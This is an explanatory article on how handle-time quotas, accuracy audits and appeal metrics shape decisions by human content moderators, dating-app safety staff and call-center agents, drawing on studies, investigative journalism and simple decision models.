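# How speed, satisfaction and appeal metrics distort enforcement decisions in safety operations

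## How review work is measured and how a measure can change a decision

Safety operations are the teams that decide whether a post, an account, a payment or an AI system's output breaks a rule, and what to do if it does. Social media companies, banks, payment firms and AI developers all run them. Software makes some of the decisions, and reviewers make the rest, including content moderators, fraud analysts and anyone else who judges items against a rule. Managers can't watch every reviewer, so they track how many cases a reviewer closes, how long each one takes, how often an auditor agrees with the decision, and how often someone appeals and wins.

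Companies collect speed, satisfaction and appeal metrics to describe enforcement decisions. The metrics can also change those decisions, because a reviewer whose job depends on a metric has a reason to think about it while deciding a case. The size and direction of this effect vary with the kind of work.

### One report, from queue to appeal

Suppose a man writes at 8 p.m. that he will "bury" his neighbor on Saturday. At 9 the next morning another user reports the post, and it joins a queue. A reviewer opens it at 2:59 p.m., scrolls back through the man's page and finds that he and the neighbor play chess every weekend. She leaves the post up after one minute of review.

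That minute is her handle time. The six hours from report to decision are the response time, and the 19 hours from posting to decision are the time to action. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses these terms but cautions that platforms use the same names for different things. A report usually spends most of its response time waiting in line, as this one did.

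Her throughput is the number of cases she closes in a given time, which at this pace is 60 an hour. A case counts as closed whether or not she removes anything. The action rate is the share of closed cases that end in a removal or some other enforcement action. Managers often like a high action rate, since it can mean that reviewers are spending their time on real problems. A service-level target is a promise to close a set share of cases within a set time, such as 90 percent within 24 hours.

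Some days later an auditor may judge the same post again. The quality score is the share of a reviewer's audited decisions that the auditor agrees with. Taking the chess joke down would have been a wrong removal (a false positive). If the threat had been real, leaving it up would have been a missed violation (a false negative). TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* adds a third type of error, in which the reviewer acts but picks the wrong action. A related measure, consistency, records how often reviewers disagree when they judge the same item separately. It needs no auditor, but reviewers can agree on a wrong answer.

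If she had removed the post, its writer could have appealed. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that someone contests. The overturn rate is the share that the company reverses on appeal, and it depends on which total is used. If 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are removals, and 50 people appeal and 20 win, the overturn rate is 40 percent of appeals, 2 percent of removals and 0.2 percent of all decisions. TSPA calls the 40 percent figure a "successful appeal rate" and uses "overturn rate" only for the smaller figures. A low overturn rate may also mean that users have given up appealing.

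Many companies also ask for a rating, called a satisfaction score, once a case is over, especially where staff talk to customers directly, as in call centers and some bank teams. The score depends on whom the company asks, because the user who reported a post wanted it removed and its author did not.

After a case closes, the company can store the decision as a label, a recorded judgment used to train safety classifiers. These models predict whether content, an account or an AI output breaks a rule.

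### Where time targets come from

Review time determines how many reviewers a platform needs. If it receives 10,000 reports a day and each takes 60 seconds, the work takes 167 hours. At six hours of reviewing per person, that requires 28 reviewers. At 40 seconds a report, it requires 19. A manager with a budget for 19 has therefore set a handle time of about 40 seconds, even if she never writes it down. According to TSPA's guide, review time is used mainly for forecasting and for judging reviewers' performance. Companies also usually calculate the cost of a decision from review time and the reviewer's pay.

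Many platforms buy review work from outside companies, known as vendors, and may write a service-level target into the contract. A vendor that closes cases late visibly misses that target, but one whose reviewers have become slightly too harsh may still meet every target unless the contract defines accuracy just as exactly.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act also sets a deadline for removing intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part of the Act, platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way to request removal, and they must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The deadline still applied in September, when the FTC's alert *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told people where to complain once 48 hours had passed. Orrick's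 *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. According to another firm's briefing, Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, a single complaint is enough to prove a violation if it shows that someone made a valid request and that the image is still live. The Act also protects platforms from claims over removals they made in good faith, even if the image turns out to have been lawful. A platform that is still unsure as the deadline approaches therefore has little legal reason to wait.

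India's deadlines are much shorter, and they depend on who is asking. SpicyIP's *Old Rule New Amnesia* (2026), a post on an Indian law blog, sorts out the amendments of February 2026:

- After a court order or a reasoned written notice from the government, a platform has three hours to disable access to unlawful content. It used to have 36.
- After a complaint from an affected person about sensitive content, it has two hours, down from 24. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, a news agency report, gives nudity and impersonation as examples.
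- After other complaints that ask for removal, it has 36 hours, down from 72.

A platform that fails to comply risks losing safe harbor, its legal immunity for what users post. SpicyIP argues that the three-hour window leaves so little time for review that complying matters more to a platform than being right. The government says the window is meant to speed up action against unlawful content, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026).

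The rise in India's removal figures may reflect blocking software rather than the country's three-hour deadline. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The amendments that set the deadline also required large platforms to use software that finds and blocks exact copies of material they had already removed on official notice, and Meta attributes the increase to that software. A petition before the Delhi High Court, in a case that resumes on January 18, lists birthday greetings and wedding invitations that Meta blocked, all with the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. If the petitioners are right, the software catches much more than exact copies. That would be a serious fault, but it would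 reveal little about how human reviewers behave under a three-hour deadline.

Britain takes a different approach. The regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* to a recent set of amendments says that providers count as compliant if they follow every relevant measure, but may choose other measures if they can show that these work as well. The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Their general rule on takedown, set out in Ofcom's *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, is that providers should act "swiftly", with no deadline in hours. Large services, and those that face several kinds of risk, should set targets for both the speed and accuracy of their decisions, balance the two, and staff their teams to meet both. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code* also calls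 for speed and accuracy targets for appeals.

A fixed removal deadline is coming for intimate images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, creates a duty to take them down within 48 hours of a report, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The newest code amendments, which Murray, the responsible minister, laid before Parliament on November 16, deal more with detection software than with speed (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

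### What a slow queue costs

There are good reasons for all these deadlines. A post stays up while it waits for review. If it draws 1,000 views an hour, a wait of 24 hours instead of six means 18,000 more views. If the post is an intimate image, each view harms the person in it, and no later decision can undo that harm. A queue that receives 100 more cases an hour than its reviewers close grows by 2,400 cases a day, and some of the waiting cases may be urgent. Speed also helps people whom a reviewer has wronged, since a wrongly blocked account stays blocked until someone hears the appeal.

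Faster work also doesn't have to be careless. TSPA's guide lists several ways to cut review time without making reviewers less attentive, such as highlighting the keywords in a long text or marking the relevant moment in a video. Most of the response time is waiting, so a company can often respond sooner by hiring more people or spreading its teams across time zones, without asking anyone to read faster.

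A target of 90 percent within 24 hours treats every case alike, so a team can meet it by closing the easy ones first. A case closed after 25 hours also counts the same as one closed after 25 days, so the target gives the team no reason to hurry once a case is late. To address part of this problem, the UK codes recommend that large and multi-risk services order their queues by how many people may see an item, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to be illegal.

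### Random error and a shifted threshold

Now give the reviewer of the chess post 20 seconds instead of 60. Two different things can go wrong.

A reviewer may make more mistakes, such as misreading a word, missing the earlier posts or hitting the wrong key. These errors are random, so they don't systematically push decisions toward removing content or leaving it up.

A measure may also change how a reviewer settles her doubts, even if she reads the post as well as before. Every reviewer has a decision threshold, which is how certain she must be that a post breaks the rule before she acts. If removal is the quicker or safer way to close a doubtful case, her threshold falls, and she takes down posts she would otherwise have left up. The threshold rises if removing posts gets her into trouble.

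A small model makes the second effect easier to see. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that the item violates the rule. Let *a* be what a wrong removal costs her personally, and *b* what a missed violation costs her, in lost bonuses, bad audits or a bad conscience. Let *t_r* be the effort of removing and *t_l* the effort of leaving up. If she removes, she can expect to pay (1 − *p*)*a* + *t_r*. If she leaves the item up, she can expect to pay *pb* + *t_l*. Removing is the cheaper choice when

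*p* > (*a* + *t_r* − *t_l*) / (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = *b* = 10 and equal effort, the threshold is 0.5, so she removes whatever she thinks more likely than not to break the rule. Suppose the company now counts successful appeals against her, and only people whose posts she removed can appeal. If that raises *a* to 30, the threshold rises to 0.75. If instead *a* stays at 10 but leaving an item up takes 4 more units of effort than removing it, the threshold falls to 0.3. This difference in effort can easily arise with video, because one bad scene is enough for a removal but a reviewer has to watch the whole video to clear it.

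A speed target affects the threshold through the effort terms. If it doubles the weight the reviewer gives to each second, the gap of 4 becomes 8 and the threshold falls to 0.1. If removal is instead the slower option, because the software demands a policy category and a written reason, a gap of 4 puts the threshold at 0.7, and doubling the gap raises it to 0.9. Whether time pressure makes reviewers harsher or more lenient therefore depends on which decision takes longer. If both take equally long, the threshold in the model does not shift, and only the random errors remain.

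A low threshold can be justified. TSPA's guide says that when an item may signal an imminent risk of serious physical harm, several wrong removals for each missed violation may be acceptable. The threshold becomes a problem when the reviewer's private *a* and *b* no longer match the harm that the two mistakes do to the people affected.

### Why the quality score can miss the difference

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, the probabilities of violating are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reviewer judges each probability correctly, and an auditor later learns the truth about every item. Even a careful reviewer gets a quarter of them wrong, because many of these items are close calls.

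| Reviewer | Wrong removals | Missed violations | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 75% |
| Threshold 0.5, one decision in ten flipped at random | 150 | 150 | 70% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 245 | 45 | 71% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 31 | 281 | 69% |

The last three reviewers have nearly the same quality score. A manager who sees only that score would send all three to the same training course, although one is sloppy, one removes far too much and one removes far too little. To tell them apart, the manager has to count wrongful removals and missed violations separately.

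Error counts can still make an unbiased reviewer look too quick to remove content. Suppose a queue holds 900 harmless items and 100 violations, and a reviewer sees every case clearly but flips one decision in ten. She wrongly removes 90 harmless items and misses 10 violations. It is fairer to compare her error rates, which are 10% for both groups and show no lean toward removal.

A reviewer who has barely looked at an item knows little beyond what is usual for the queue. If one report in five is justified, her *p* starts at 0.2 and stays there unless she reads more. With a threshold of 0.5, she leaves the item up. Time pressure has then systematically increased missed violations, even though her threshold hasn't moved. So a drop in removals under pressure doesn't by itself prove that reviewers have changed their standard, because they may have stopped reading the items instead.

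### Rewarding the part that is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives the classic explanation of why a reviewer would stop reading even though her manager also wants accuracy. It considers a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder for her, as it does when both have to fit into the same hour, a stronger reward for the measured task leads her to shift effort to it from the unmeasured one.

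For two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, they derive the best reward per unit of measured output:

(*B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*) / (1 + *rσ²*(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂²*/*C₂₂*)).

*B₁* and *B₂* are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C₁₂* is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker puts more effort into it. The rest of the denominator reduces the reward when the measure is noisy (*σ²*) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*). If speed is worth 10, care is worth 20 and *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* is one half, the numerator is 10 − 10 = 0. The best reward for speed is then zero, even though the employer values speed and can measure it perfectly. This result assumes that the worker takes some care without being paid for it, out of pride or habit, because otherwise a reward for speed would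 have no care to displace.

Review work fits the model imperfectly because accuracy is measured too. TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety* lists it next to review time among the criteria for judging moderators. But accuracy is measured much less well than time. The computer logs the handle time of every case as it closes, with no extra reviewing. Checking accuracy takes a second person, who may also be wrong, and where the company audits only a sample, most mistakes never affect anyone's score. A reviewer who saves 40 seconds on a case is certain to have the saving recorded and runs only a small risk of a bad mark the next week. Reviewers therefore still have an incentive to favor speed, though a weaker one than in the pure case.

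The trade-off between speed and care can also disappear. If *C₁₂* is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding speed also increases care. For example, a reviewer who memorizes the rules to work faster will probably make better decisions too. The effect in a given team depends on whether reviewers save time by knowing the rules better or by examining cases less closely, and handle time can't be used to distinguish the two.

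## Content moderators working to item quotas and accuracy scores

Content moderators review posts, videos, live streams and profiles, often for a vendor. Many have to meet both an item quota, which sets how many cases they close per hour or shift, and a minimum quality score, which their employers usually call accuracy. If time pressure makes reviewers favor whichever decision is quicker, as the threshold model predicts, even the number of clicks each decision takes could influence what they decide. Researchers in India observed this effect in one reviewer.

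### Sixteen reviewers in India

For *To let content be or not be*, a 2025 study in *New Media & Society*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial content moderators in India about how they reach decisions. They also watched some of the moderators work over a shared screen, which adds a good deal to the interviews because people don't always notice their own shortcuts.

The reviewers handled material from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, according to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the study. They routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. That leaves 19 seconds per item with no breaks, or 17 with an hour of breaks, and the release gives a range of 15 to 20. Their employers also expected at least 95 percent accuracy, according to the researchers' own short article, *Hard labour conditions of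 online moderators* (2025). A reviewer can meet that standard and still make 75 mistakes a shift.

One of the 16, a 28-year-old woman, reviewed audio for an Indian social media platform. She told the researchers that she would never recommend de-ranking, which leaves an item online but shows it to fewer people, because it took too long. De-ranking took her four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. If each step takes two seconds (an invented figure), de-ranking takes four seconds longer, which is a fifth of her time for the item. If she de-ranked fifty items in a shift, she would finish about ten items behind.

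One moderator skipped items flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another reviewer dealt with them. These were missed violations, though some of the misses were temporary.

The press release describes a different result, in which reviewers on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic content altogether because removal took two steps and de-ranking took four. In these cases the reviewer is right to act but chooses too harsh an action.

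Both accounts may be correct, since the reviewers worked on different platforms. Where a reviewer can skip an item, doing so takes almost no effort. If she can't skip, she has to make a decision, and removal is the quickest one that does anything about the problem. Reviewers avoiding the same two extra steps could therefore leave an impersonator's profile fully visible on one platform and delete it on another.

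Many moderators apparently can't skip items. An expert interviewed for *Engineered precarities* (2026), which the German development agency GIZ produced with the Aapti Institute, described content moderators who had to handle every ticket they received. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar reports from Africa.

The researchers saw another shortcut in the use of detection software. The software highlights words, transcribes speech or recognizes objects in pictures, and the reviewer is supposed to decide whether the flagged item breaks a rule or is, for example, a joke. A woman who reviewed text and images said her supervisor told her to make sure no word highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. During the screen-share, she deleted the highlighted words without considering their context.

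This habit increases wrong removals. If "breast" is on the list, reviewers will delete it even when a nurse writes that she screens women for breast cancer. The habit could also increase missed violations, because a reviewer who looks only for yellow words will pass an insult that contains none of them, though the researchers describe only the deletions.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the quota. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute it to tight timelines, and a supervisor with a team target has an obvious motive to give such an instruction. But the reviewer was following an order, and she might have followed it just as faithfully if she'd had a minute per profile. The tools also often show an item without the conversation around it, and extra time wouldn't help a reviewer recognize a joke if the software has hidden the line before it.

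Over time, the reviewers also reduced the long guidelines to a private list of dos and don'ts based on unmistakable violations. This probably leads mainly to more missed violations, since a polite scam or a threat in slang won't be on the list. Wrong removals can also rise if the list omits exceptions. For example, a reviewer who remembers "no corpses" but forgets that news footage is allowed will remove that footage. Neither Chatterjee and colleagues nor the university's release gives a count of either error.

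A short list can reflect experience, since a reviewer who knows the rules well also carries a compressed version in her head, which makes her faster and more accurate. But the researchers worry about why the reviewers they studied compressed the rules. Some were freelancers with no job security, and a message in one work group told anyone who couldn't meet the targets that they could leave. Those conditions give a reviewer good reason to keep the rules that are quick to apply and forget the others.

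The press release also describes an effect on the order of work, with reviewers picking out content they could assess quickly and leaving complex cases outstanding. As a result, the cases that most need human judgment wait longest.

Chatterjee and colleagues explain reviewers' decisions as sensemaking, the process by which people settle on a workable account of an unclear situation. They describe four mental processes that combine in a decision: spotting patterns, personal perception, knowledge shared among colleagues, and "process optimization", which covers shortcuts like avoiding the four-step option. Reviewers apply what they learn to later cases. The researchers conclude that decisions are "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that a reviewer looks for an answer that seems reasonable, and two reviewers can find different reasonable answers to the same post.

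The study is good evidence that the shortcuts exist but poor evidence of how common they are, because sixteen people are too few to represent an industry and most of the findings are self-reported. It also had no comparison group of reviewers without quotas, who might avoid a tedious four-step menu too.

Chatterjee and colleagues recommend that platforms require the same number of steps for every action, give reviewers a rulebook they can search quickly and sort queues by type of violation. A platform could fairly easily test whether the extra clicks needed to de-rank content discourage reviewers from doing it, by equalizing the steps for half its reviewers and leaving everyone's quota unchanged. If the clicks do discourage them, that half should start de-ranking more.

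### Learning to agree with the auditor

A quota alone would reward reviewers for making random decisions, so employers pair it with an accuracy score. But the score measures agreement with an auditor, so a reviewer can raise it by getting better at predicting the auditor's decisions.

The best-known description of how this works is *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019). Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor that reviewed posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. Facebook had told its vendors to put accuracy above every other metric and set a target of 95 percent. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

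One reviewer, whom Newton calls Miguel, judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain if his daily count fell into the 200s. Asking a more senior colleague for help also took up his time. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 decisions for another Cognizant employee to audit. Facebook staff then checked some of the audits.

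A sample that small makes the score depend heavily on luck. With 50 audits, a reviewer can have two disagreements and still meet the target, but a third lowers her score to 94 percent and she misses it. Suppose auditors would agree with 95 percent of all her decisions. By the binomial formula, she has a 46 percent chance of missing the target in any given week. A better reviewer, with a 97 percent agreement rate across all her decisions, would miss it about one week in five, while a reviewer with a 92 percent rate would meet it nearly one week in four.

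Reviewers in Phoenix believed that an accuracy score below 95 put their jobs at risk, so those two or three audits mattered to them. Miguel thought little of the score. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement", he told Newton. If he and the auditor both let through an obvious sale of heroin, he said, Cognizant got credit for a correct decision.

Scoring reviewers on agreement with an auditor can also push them away from decisions they believe are right. Suppose a reviewer is 70 percent sure that a post is a real threat, but knows that her auditor treats nine out of ten such posts as jokes. Removing the post would protect the person threatened, but her score depends on predicting the auditor's decision, which gives her a reason to leave the post up.

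Reviewers scored on agreement with an auditor may learn to predict the auditor, which often does no harm. The auditor may know the policy better than the reviewer, and then learning to predict the auditor is much the same as learning the policy. A platform with thousands of reviewers also needs them to apply the same rules, because a user shouldn't lose a post just because it reached an unusually strict reviewer. Scoring by agreement works badly when the auditor's own answer is unsettled.

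Reviewers in Phoenix had to reconcile Facebook's public rules, a longer internal version, a 15,000-word supplement and almost daily updates, which appeared out of order in an internal news feed. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated update was at the top of the feed. After events such as the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers would tell reviewers to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up, so a reviewer could lose a point for a decision that had been correct earlier that day.

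The site sometimes made up rules. Facebook's standards didn't explicitly cover erotic asphyxiation, and three former reviewers said a team leader decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers depressed the skin. This rule is easy to audit because two people looking at the same picture will usually agree on whether the skin is depressed. But it has little to do with whether someone in the picture is being hurt, so a team could score very well for accuracy without protecting anyone.

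Facebook also counted a removal as an error if the reviewer chose the wrong reason for it. This gives a doubtful reviewer an incentive to leave posts up. Let *p* be the chance that the auditor finds a violation, and *c* the chance that a reviewer who removes a violating post picks the same reason as the auditor. Removing the post then earns agreement with probability *pc*, and leaving it up earns agreement with probability 1 − *p*. Removal is the better bet only when

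*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

To maximize her accuracy score, a reviewer who always picks the right reason should remove any post she thinks is more than 50 percent likely to be a violation. If she picks the right reason 70 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 59 percent, and if she picks it half the time, to 67 percent. The effect is strongest where several rules overlap, as in a post that may be both a threat and a slur. It is unclear from Newton's reporting whether reviewers in Phoenix became more lenient for this reason. The incentive runs in the opposite direction from the two-step removal button in India, so a quota and a quality score can partly offset each other.

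Reviewers could also dispute an error with the auditor, which they called "getting the point back". Because the auditor decided what counted as an error, they had good reason to dispute every one. Cognizant later made this harder by requiring a senior colleague to approve each dispute first. A former auditor whom Newton calls Randy said that reviewers had confronted him in the parking lot five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling, and that he started bringing a gun to work. An auditor in that position has a strong motive to agree with the reviewer, and agreeing would raise the site's score without improving its decisions.

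Cognizant told Newton it would investigate the safety and management problems employees had described. A Facebook spokeswoman said the employees' stories did not reflect the day-to-day experience of most of its contractors. Facebook also invited Newton to the site, where five volunteers, with their boss sitting beside them, said they felt safe and supported.

Reports from 2026 describe much the same arrangement. GIZ drew on more than 35 expert interviews and three meetings with workers, researchers and others, covering content moderation and data labeling for AI. Employers measure workers on speed, volume and accuracy, and a poor result can lead to a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal. Some employers discipline a whole team for its results. One interviewee described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and a participant in one of the meetings said that workers weren't allowed a single mistake.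 GIZ also heard that some workers find ways to cheat these systems. GIZ was investigating working conditions and has no figures on how the metrics affected decisions.

*Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), a report supported by a British trade union, draws on interviews with 11 people who did moderation and related work for TikTok in London. It describes the period before the company's mass layoffs there in August 2025. Moderators' target was first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or 21 seconds a video. They had to watch every video to the end, and mostly did so at double speed. At that speed, a moderator can watch 42 seconds of footage in 21 seconds, with no time left to think about it, so a longer video puts them behind.

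These reviewers also needed a quality score above 90 percent. One of them said that scoring below 90 at least three times in a row led to a performance improvement plan, which he called a way of letting people go. Reviewers argued with the quality analysts over individual decisions, as reviewers in Phoenix had. Waiting for three misses in a row removes some of the luck. The 95 percent reviewer in the earlier example misses a 95 percent target in 46 percent of weeks, but has only about a 10 percent chance of missing it in all of any given three consecutive weeks.

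TikTok's bonuses depended more on chance. The same reviewer said that a colleague who did just 0.2 percent better might get the bonus instead. If that refers to the quality score, a single disagreement with an auditor would change a reviewer's score by more than 0.2 percent unless auditors checked at least 500 of that reviewer's decisions.

The labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 content moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Bonuses made up as much as 70 percent of total pay, and employers withheld them as a form of discipline, according to a summary in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. With so much pay at risk, a reviewer may care more about agreeing with the auditor than about making the right decision.

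According to the same summary, workers in Colombia and Kenya had 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either the reviewers spent much of the shift on something else or their average time per case was longer than reported.

Most of this research set out to document harm to the workers, and its evidence on that is much stronger than its evidence on enforcement decisions. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa with standard clinical questionnaires and found that 55 percent had moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. The survey did not measure their decisions, although such distress very likely affects their concentration.

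### Reports of assault at dating apps

When someone reports a rape to a dating app, a reviewer has to decide whether to ban the accused user, and the evidence is seldom all on one screen. The reviewer may need to read both users' messages, look for earlier reports about the accused user, find that user's other accounts and reply to the person who made the report. Several apps nevertheless set hourly quotas for this work.

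Journalists have documented the quotas in some detail. ProPublica's *Addressing rape in four minutes or less*, a 2021 investigation with Columbia Journalism Investigations, drew on more than 50 current and former employees of dating companies and on screenshots of internal targets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind every swipe* (2023) drew on more than 40 workers at Bumble, Grindr and Match Group's apps, which include Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid. A companion piece, *Toxicity and trauma* (2023), describes the shifts of one Bumble freelancer in Brazil.

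| Work | Cases per hour | Average time per case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OkCupid, complex complaints including sexual assault | 15 | 4 minutes | ProPublica |
| Hinge, profiles, before July 2020 | 35 | 103 seconds | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| Hinge, profiles, from July 2020 | 52 | 69 seconds | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| Hinge, profiles flagged by software | up to 60 | 60 seconds | ProPublica |
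| Bumble, freelancer's queue of abuse reports | 100 | 36 seconds | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |

Four minutes is much longer than the 19 seconds in India and may be enough for a billing question, but cases vary widely. If an OkCupid reviewer spends half an hour on one report of rape, she has about two minutes for each of the other 14 cases due that hour. Employees at several apps told ProPublica that a complicated case could put them behind for the rest of the day. Under the quota, a careful investigation therefore counts against her and leaves less time for whoever is next in the queue.

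At Hinge and Bumble, junior reviewers could pass the most serious cases to specialists. The freelancer in Brazil, for example, sent suspected child abuse to a senior team. Being able to escalate cases makes a 36-second target less alarming, provided that the reviewer can recognize a serious case in that time.

Reviewers at PartnerHero, Grindr's vendor, also had quality scores, which they had to keep at 92 percent or higher. Bumble paid some freelancers between 3p and 7p per report, depending on how well their answers to sample cases matched a manager's. A freelancer who closed 100 reports an hour would earn £3 at the lowest rate and £7 at the highest. This gave freelancers some reason to be accurate, because a better score raised their pay for every report. But the scheme rewarded agreement with the manager on the sample cases, and once the rate was set, freelancers could earn more only by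 working faster.

Whether a hurried reviewer bans too readily or too rarely depends partly on the ban policy. Some apps told reviewers to ban a user after one accusation unless something contradicted it, according to ProPublica. A hurried reviewer can then ban the user without looking for contradicting evidence, which risks wrongful bans. Other apps had no set protocol, so banning someone took an investigation or a discussion with a manager. At those apps, the quick way to close a case is to send a stock reply.

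The failures journalists found were mostly missed violations and long delays. In ProPublica's questionnaire, 71 people said they had reported a sexual assault to an app, and about half of them never heard back (the article gives both 34 and 37). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism saw one woman's report of an assault after a Hinge date. The report went unanswered until she followed up a year later, when Hinge banned the man. Bumble aimed to resolve every report within 48 hours, but staff said serious cases sometimes waited for weeks.

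These investigations don't show how many people the apps banned wrongly. ProPublica had asked to hear from people affected by sexual violence, and it described its sample as voluntary and nonscientific. A man who lost his account over a false report had no reason to answer. The investigations were therefore very unlikely to find wrongful bans, even if hurried reviewers were making that mistake as well as missing violations.

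Quotas also tend to appear where there aren't enough reviewers, which makes it hard to tell whether the quota or the shortage caused a failure. A Bumble specialist said the company responded to a huge backlog by pushing staff for higher numbers when it should have hired more people. If she is right, the shortage produced both the delays and the targets, and dropping the targets would not have shortened the queue. Bumble withdrew one set of stricter targets after its specialists objected. In its survey about those targets, 71 percent of responses named lack of time as the main obstacle to meeting them.

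A case at Match Group shows that enforcement failures can have causes other than quotas and accuracy scores. *Dating App Cover-Up*, which The Markup published in February 2025 after an 18-month investigation, describes the case of Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist. A woman reported him to Hinge for rape in September 2020, but he stayed on Match Group's apps until his arrest in 2023. A court later convicted him of drugging or sexually assaulting 11 women and sentenced him to at least 158 years in prison.

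According to the investigation, Michael Lawrie, who led OkCupid's safety team, objected in a 2021 internal report to rating safety staff by how many cases they handled per hour, which he said turned them into "production-line workers". He said his team had come under pressure to speed up its investigations, and that after he left in 2022 much of its work went to contractors with little training and severe quotas. Another employee wrote that the company's "obsession with metrics" was potentially dangerous.

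But nothing in the investigation links the Matthews case to a quota. The reporters set up Tinder accounts and reported them for sexual assault. Tinder soon banned the accounts, but the reporters could then open new ones with the same name, birthday and photos. Six of the women sued Match Group in December 2025, alleging that the company had told one survivor that Matthews was "permanently banned", according to The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit*. If so, the reviewer made the right decision but the software failed to enforce it, and more time to review the case would not have helped.

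The companies dispute much of the criticism. Match Group told The Markup that it takes every report of misconduct seriously and removes and blocks accounts that break its rules on such behavior. In 2023 it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its safety teams had grown by 30 percent in a year. Bumble said its freelancers chose their own tasks and workload, which is hard to reconcile with the freelancer's account of a target of 100 reports an hour. Bumble also said it had doubled its investment in safety since 2021 and reduced the delays. Grindr said it had worked with PartnerHero to improve training and processes. Three former employees of TaskUs, a vendor for Tinder and Bumble, described their conditions as broadly good, though one called his pay far too low.

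A quota increase at Hinge came closest to a proper test of how quotas affect reviewers' decisions. In July 2020 Hinge's American reviewers complained that their target had risen from 35 profiles an hour to 52, which cut the time for each profile by a third. One of them told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the higher quota left "more chances of getting things wrong". Hinge was grading these reviewers every week, so it could have compared their wrongful bans and missed violations before and after the change, but the only public evidence of the effect is that reviewer's recollection.

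## Call center agents measured on handle time and customer satisfaction

Call centers keep the kind of records that could have settled the question at Hinge. The phone system times every call, many companies ask callers for a rating afterwards, and managers sometimes change the bonus rules, so researchers can compare what agents did before and after a change. Unlike reviewers, most agents help callers with bills and passwords and seldom judge whether anyone broke a rule. But handle time and satisfaction scores put pressure on them too, and researchers have measured the effects much better in agents than in content moderators.

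### Hanging up to rest

The crudest way to shorten a call is to hang up on the customer. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), Brown, Gans and colleagues analyzed a full year of calls, from 1999, to a small call center run by an Israeli bank. About 450,000 callers asked to speak to an agent that year, and about 80 percent got through. Until October, 7 percent of answered calls lasted less than 10 seconds, barely enough for a greeting. The center's manager discovered that most of these calls were short because agents had hung up on customers to get extra rest. The center took steps to stop this in October, and the share was 2 percent in November and December. If hang-ups account for the whole difference, agents had been cutting off about 1,500 callers a month.

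The evidence doesn't establish that a speed target caused the hang-ups at this bank. The only motive Brown and colleagues report there is rest, and an agent with no target might also want a break. They do write that such hang-ups are not uncommon in call centers generally, and that they often result from incentives that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled.

A target for average handle time, however, would have made the hang-ups look like good work. Suppose an agent's normal calls average 200 seconds. If she drops 7 percent of her callers after five seconds, her average falls to 186 seconds, and she appears 7 percent faster. Many of the people she dropped will call again, adding to the center's call volume. A manager can spot the problem far more easily by looking at the lengths of individual calls than at an average. The same check would work for a safety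 team, where a cluster of two-second decisions on ten-minute videos would be hard to explain innocently.

Internal documents from the software company Intuit list "patterns of excessively short calls" as grounds for removing an agent, according to ProPublica's *Meet the Customer Service Reps for Disney and Airbnb* (2020). Intuit also measured the silence in each call and counted it against the agent. A former employee said some agents got around this by turning up the TV.

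A company can raise throughput in written chat by having each agent serve several customers at once. *When More Is Less*, a study of a large American service company, compared the company's server logs with chat transcripts and customer surveys. When agents handled more chats at once, customers waited longer for replies and agents resolved fewer of their problems. Service suffered even though these agents were working as required, unlike the ones in Israel, who were avoiding work.

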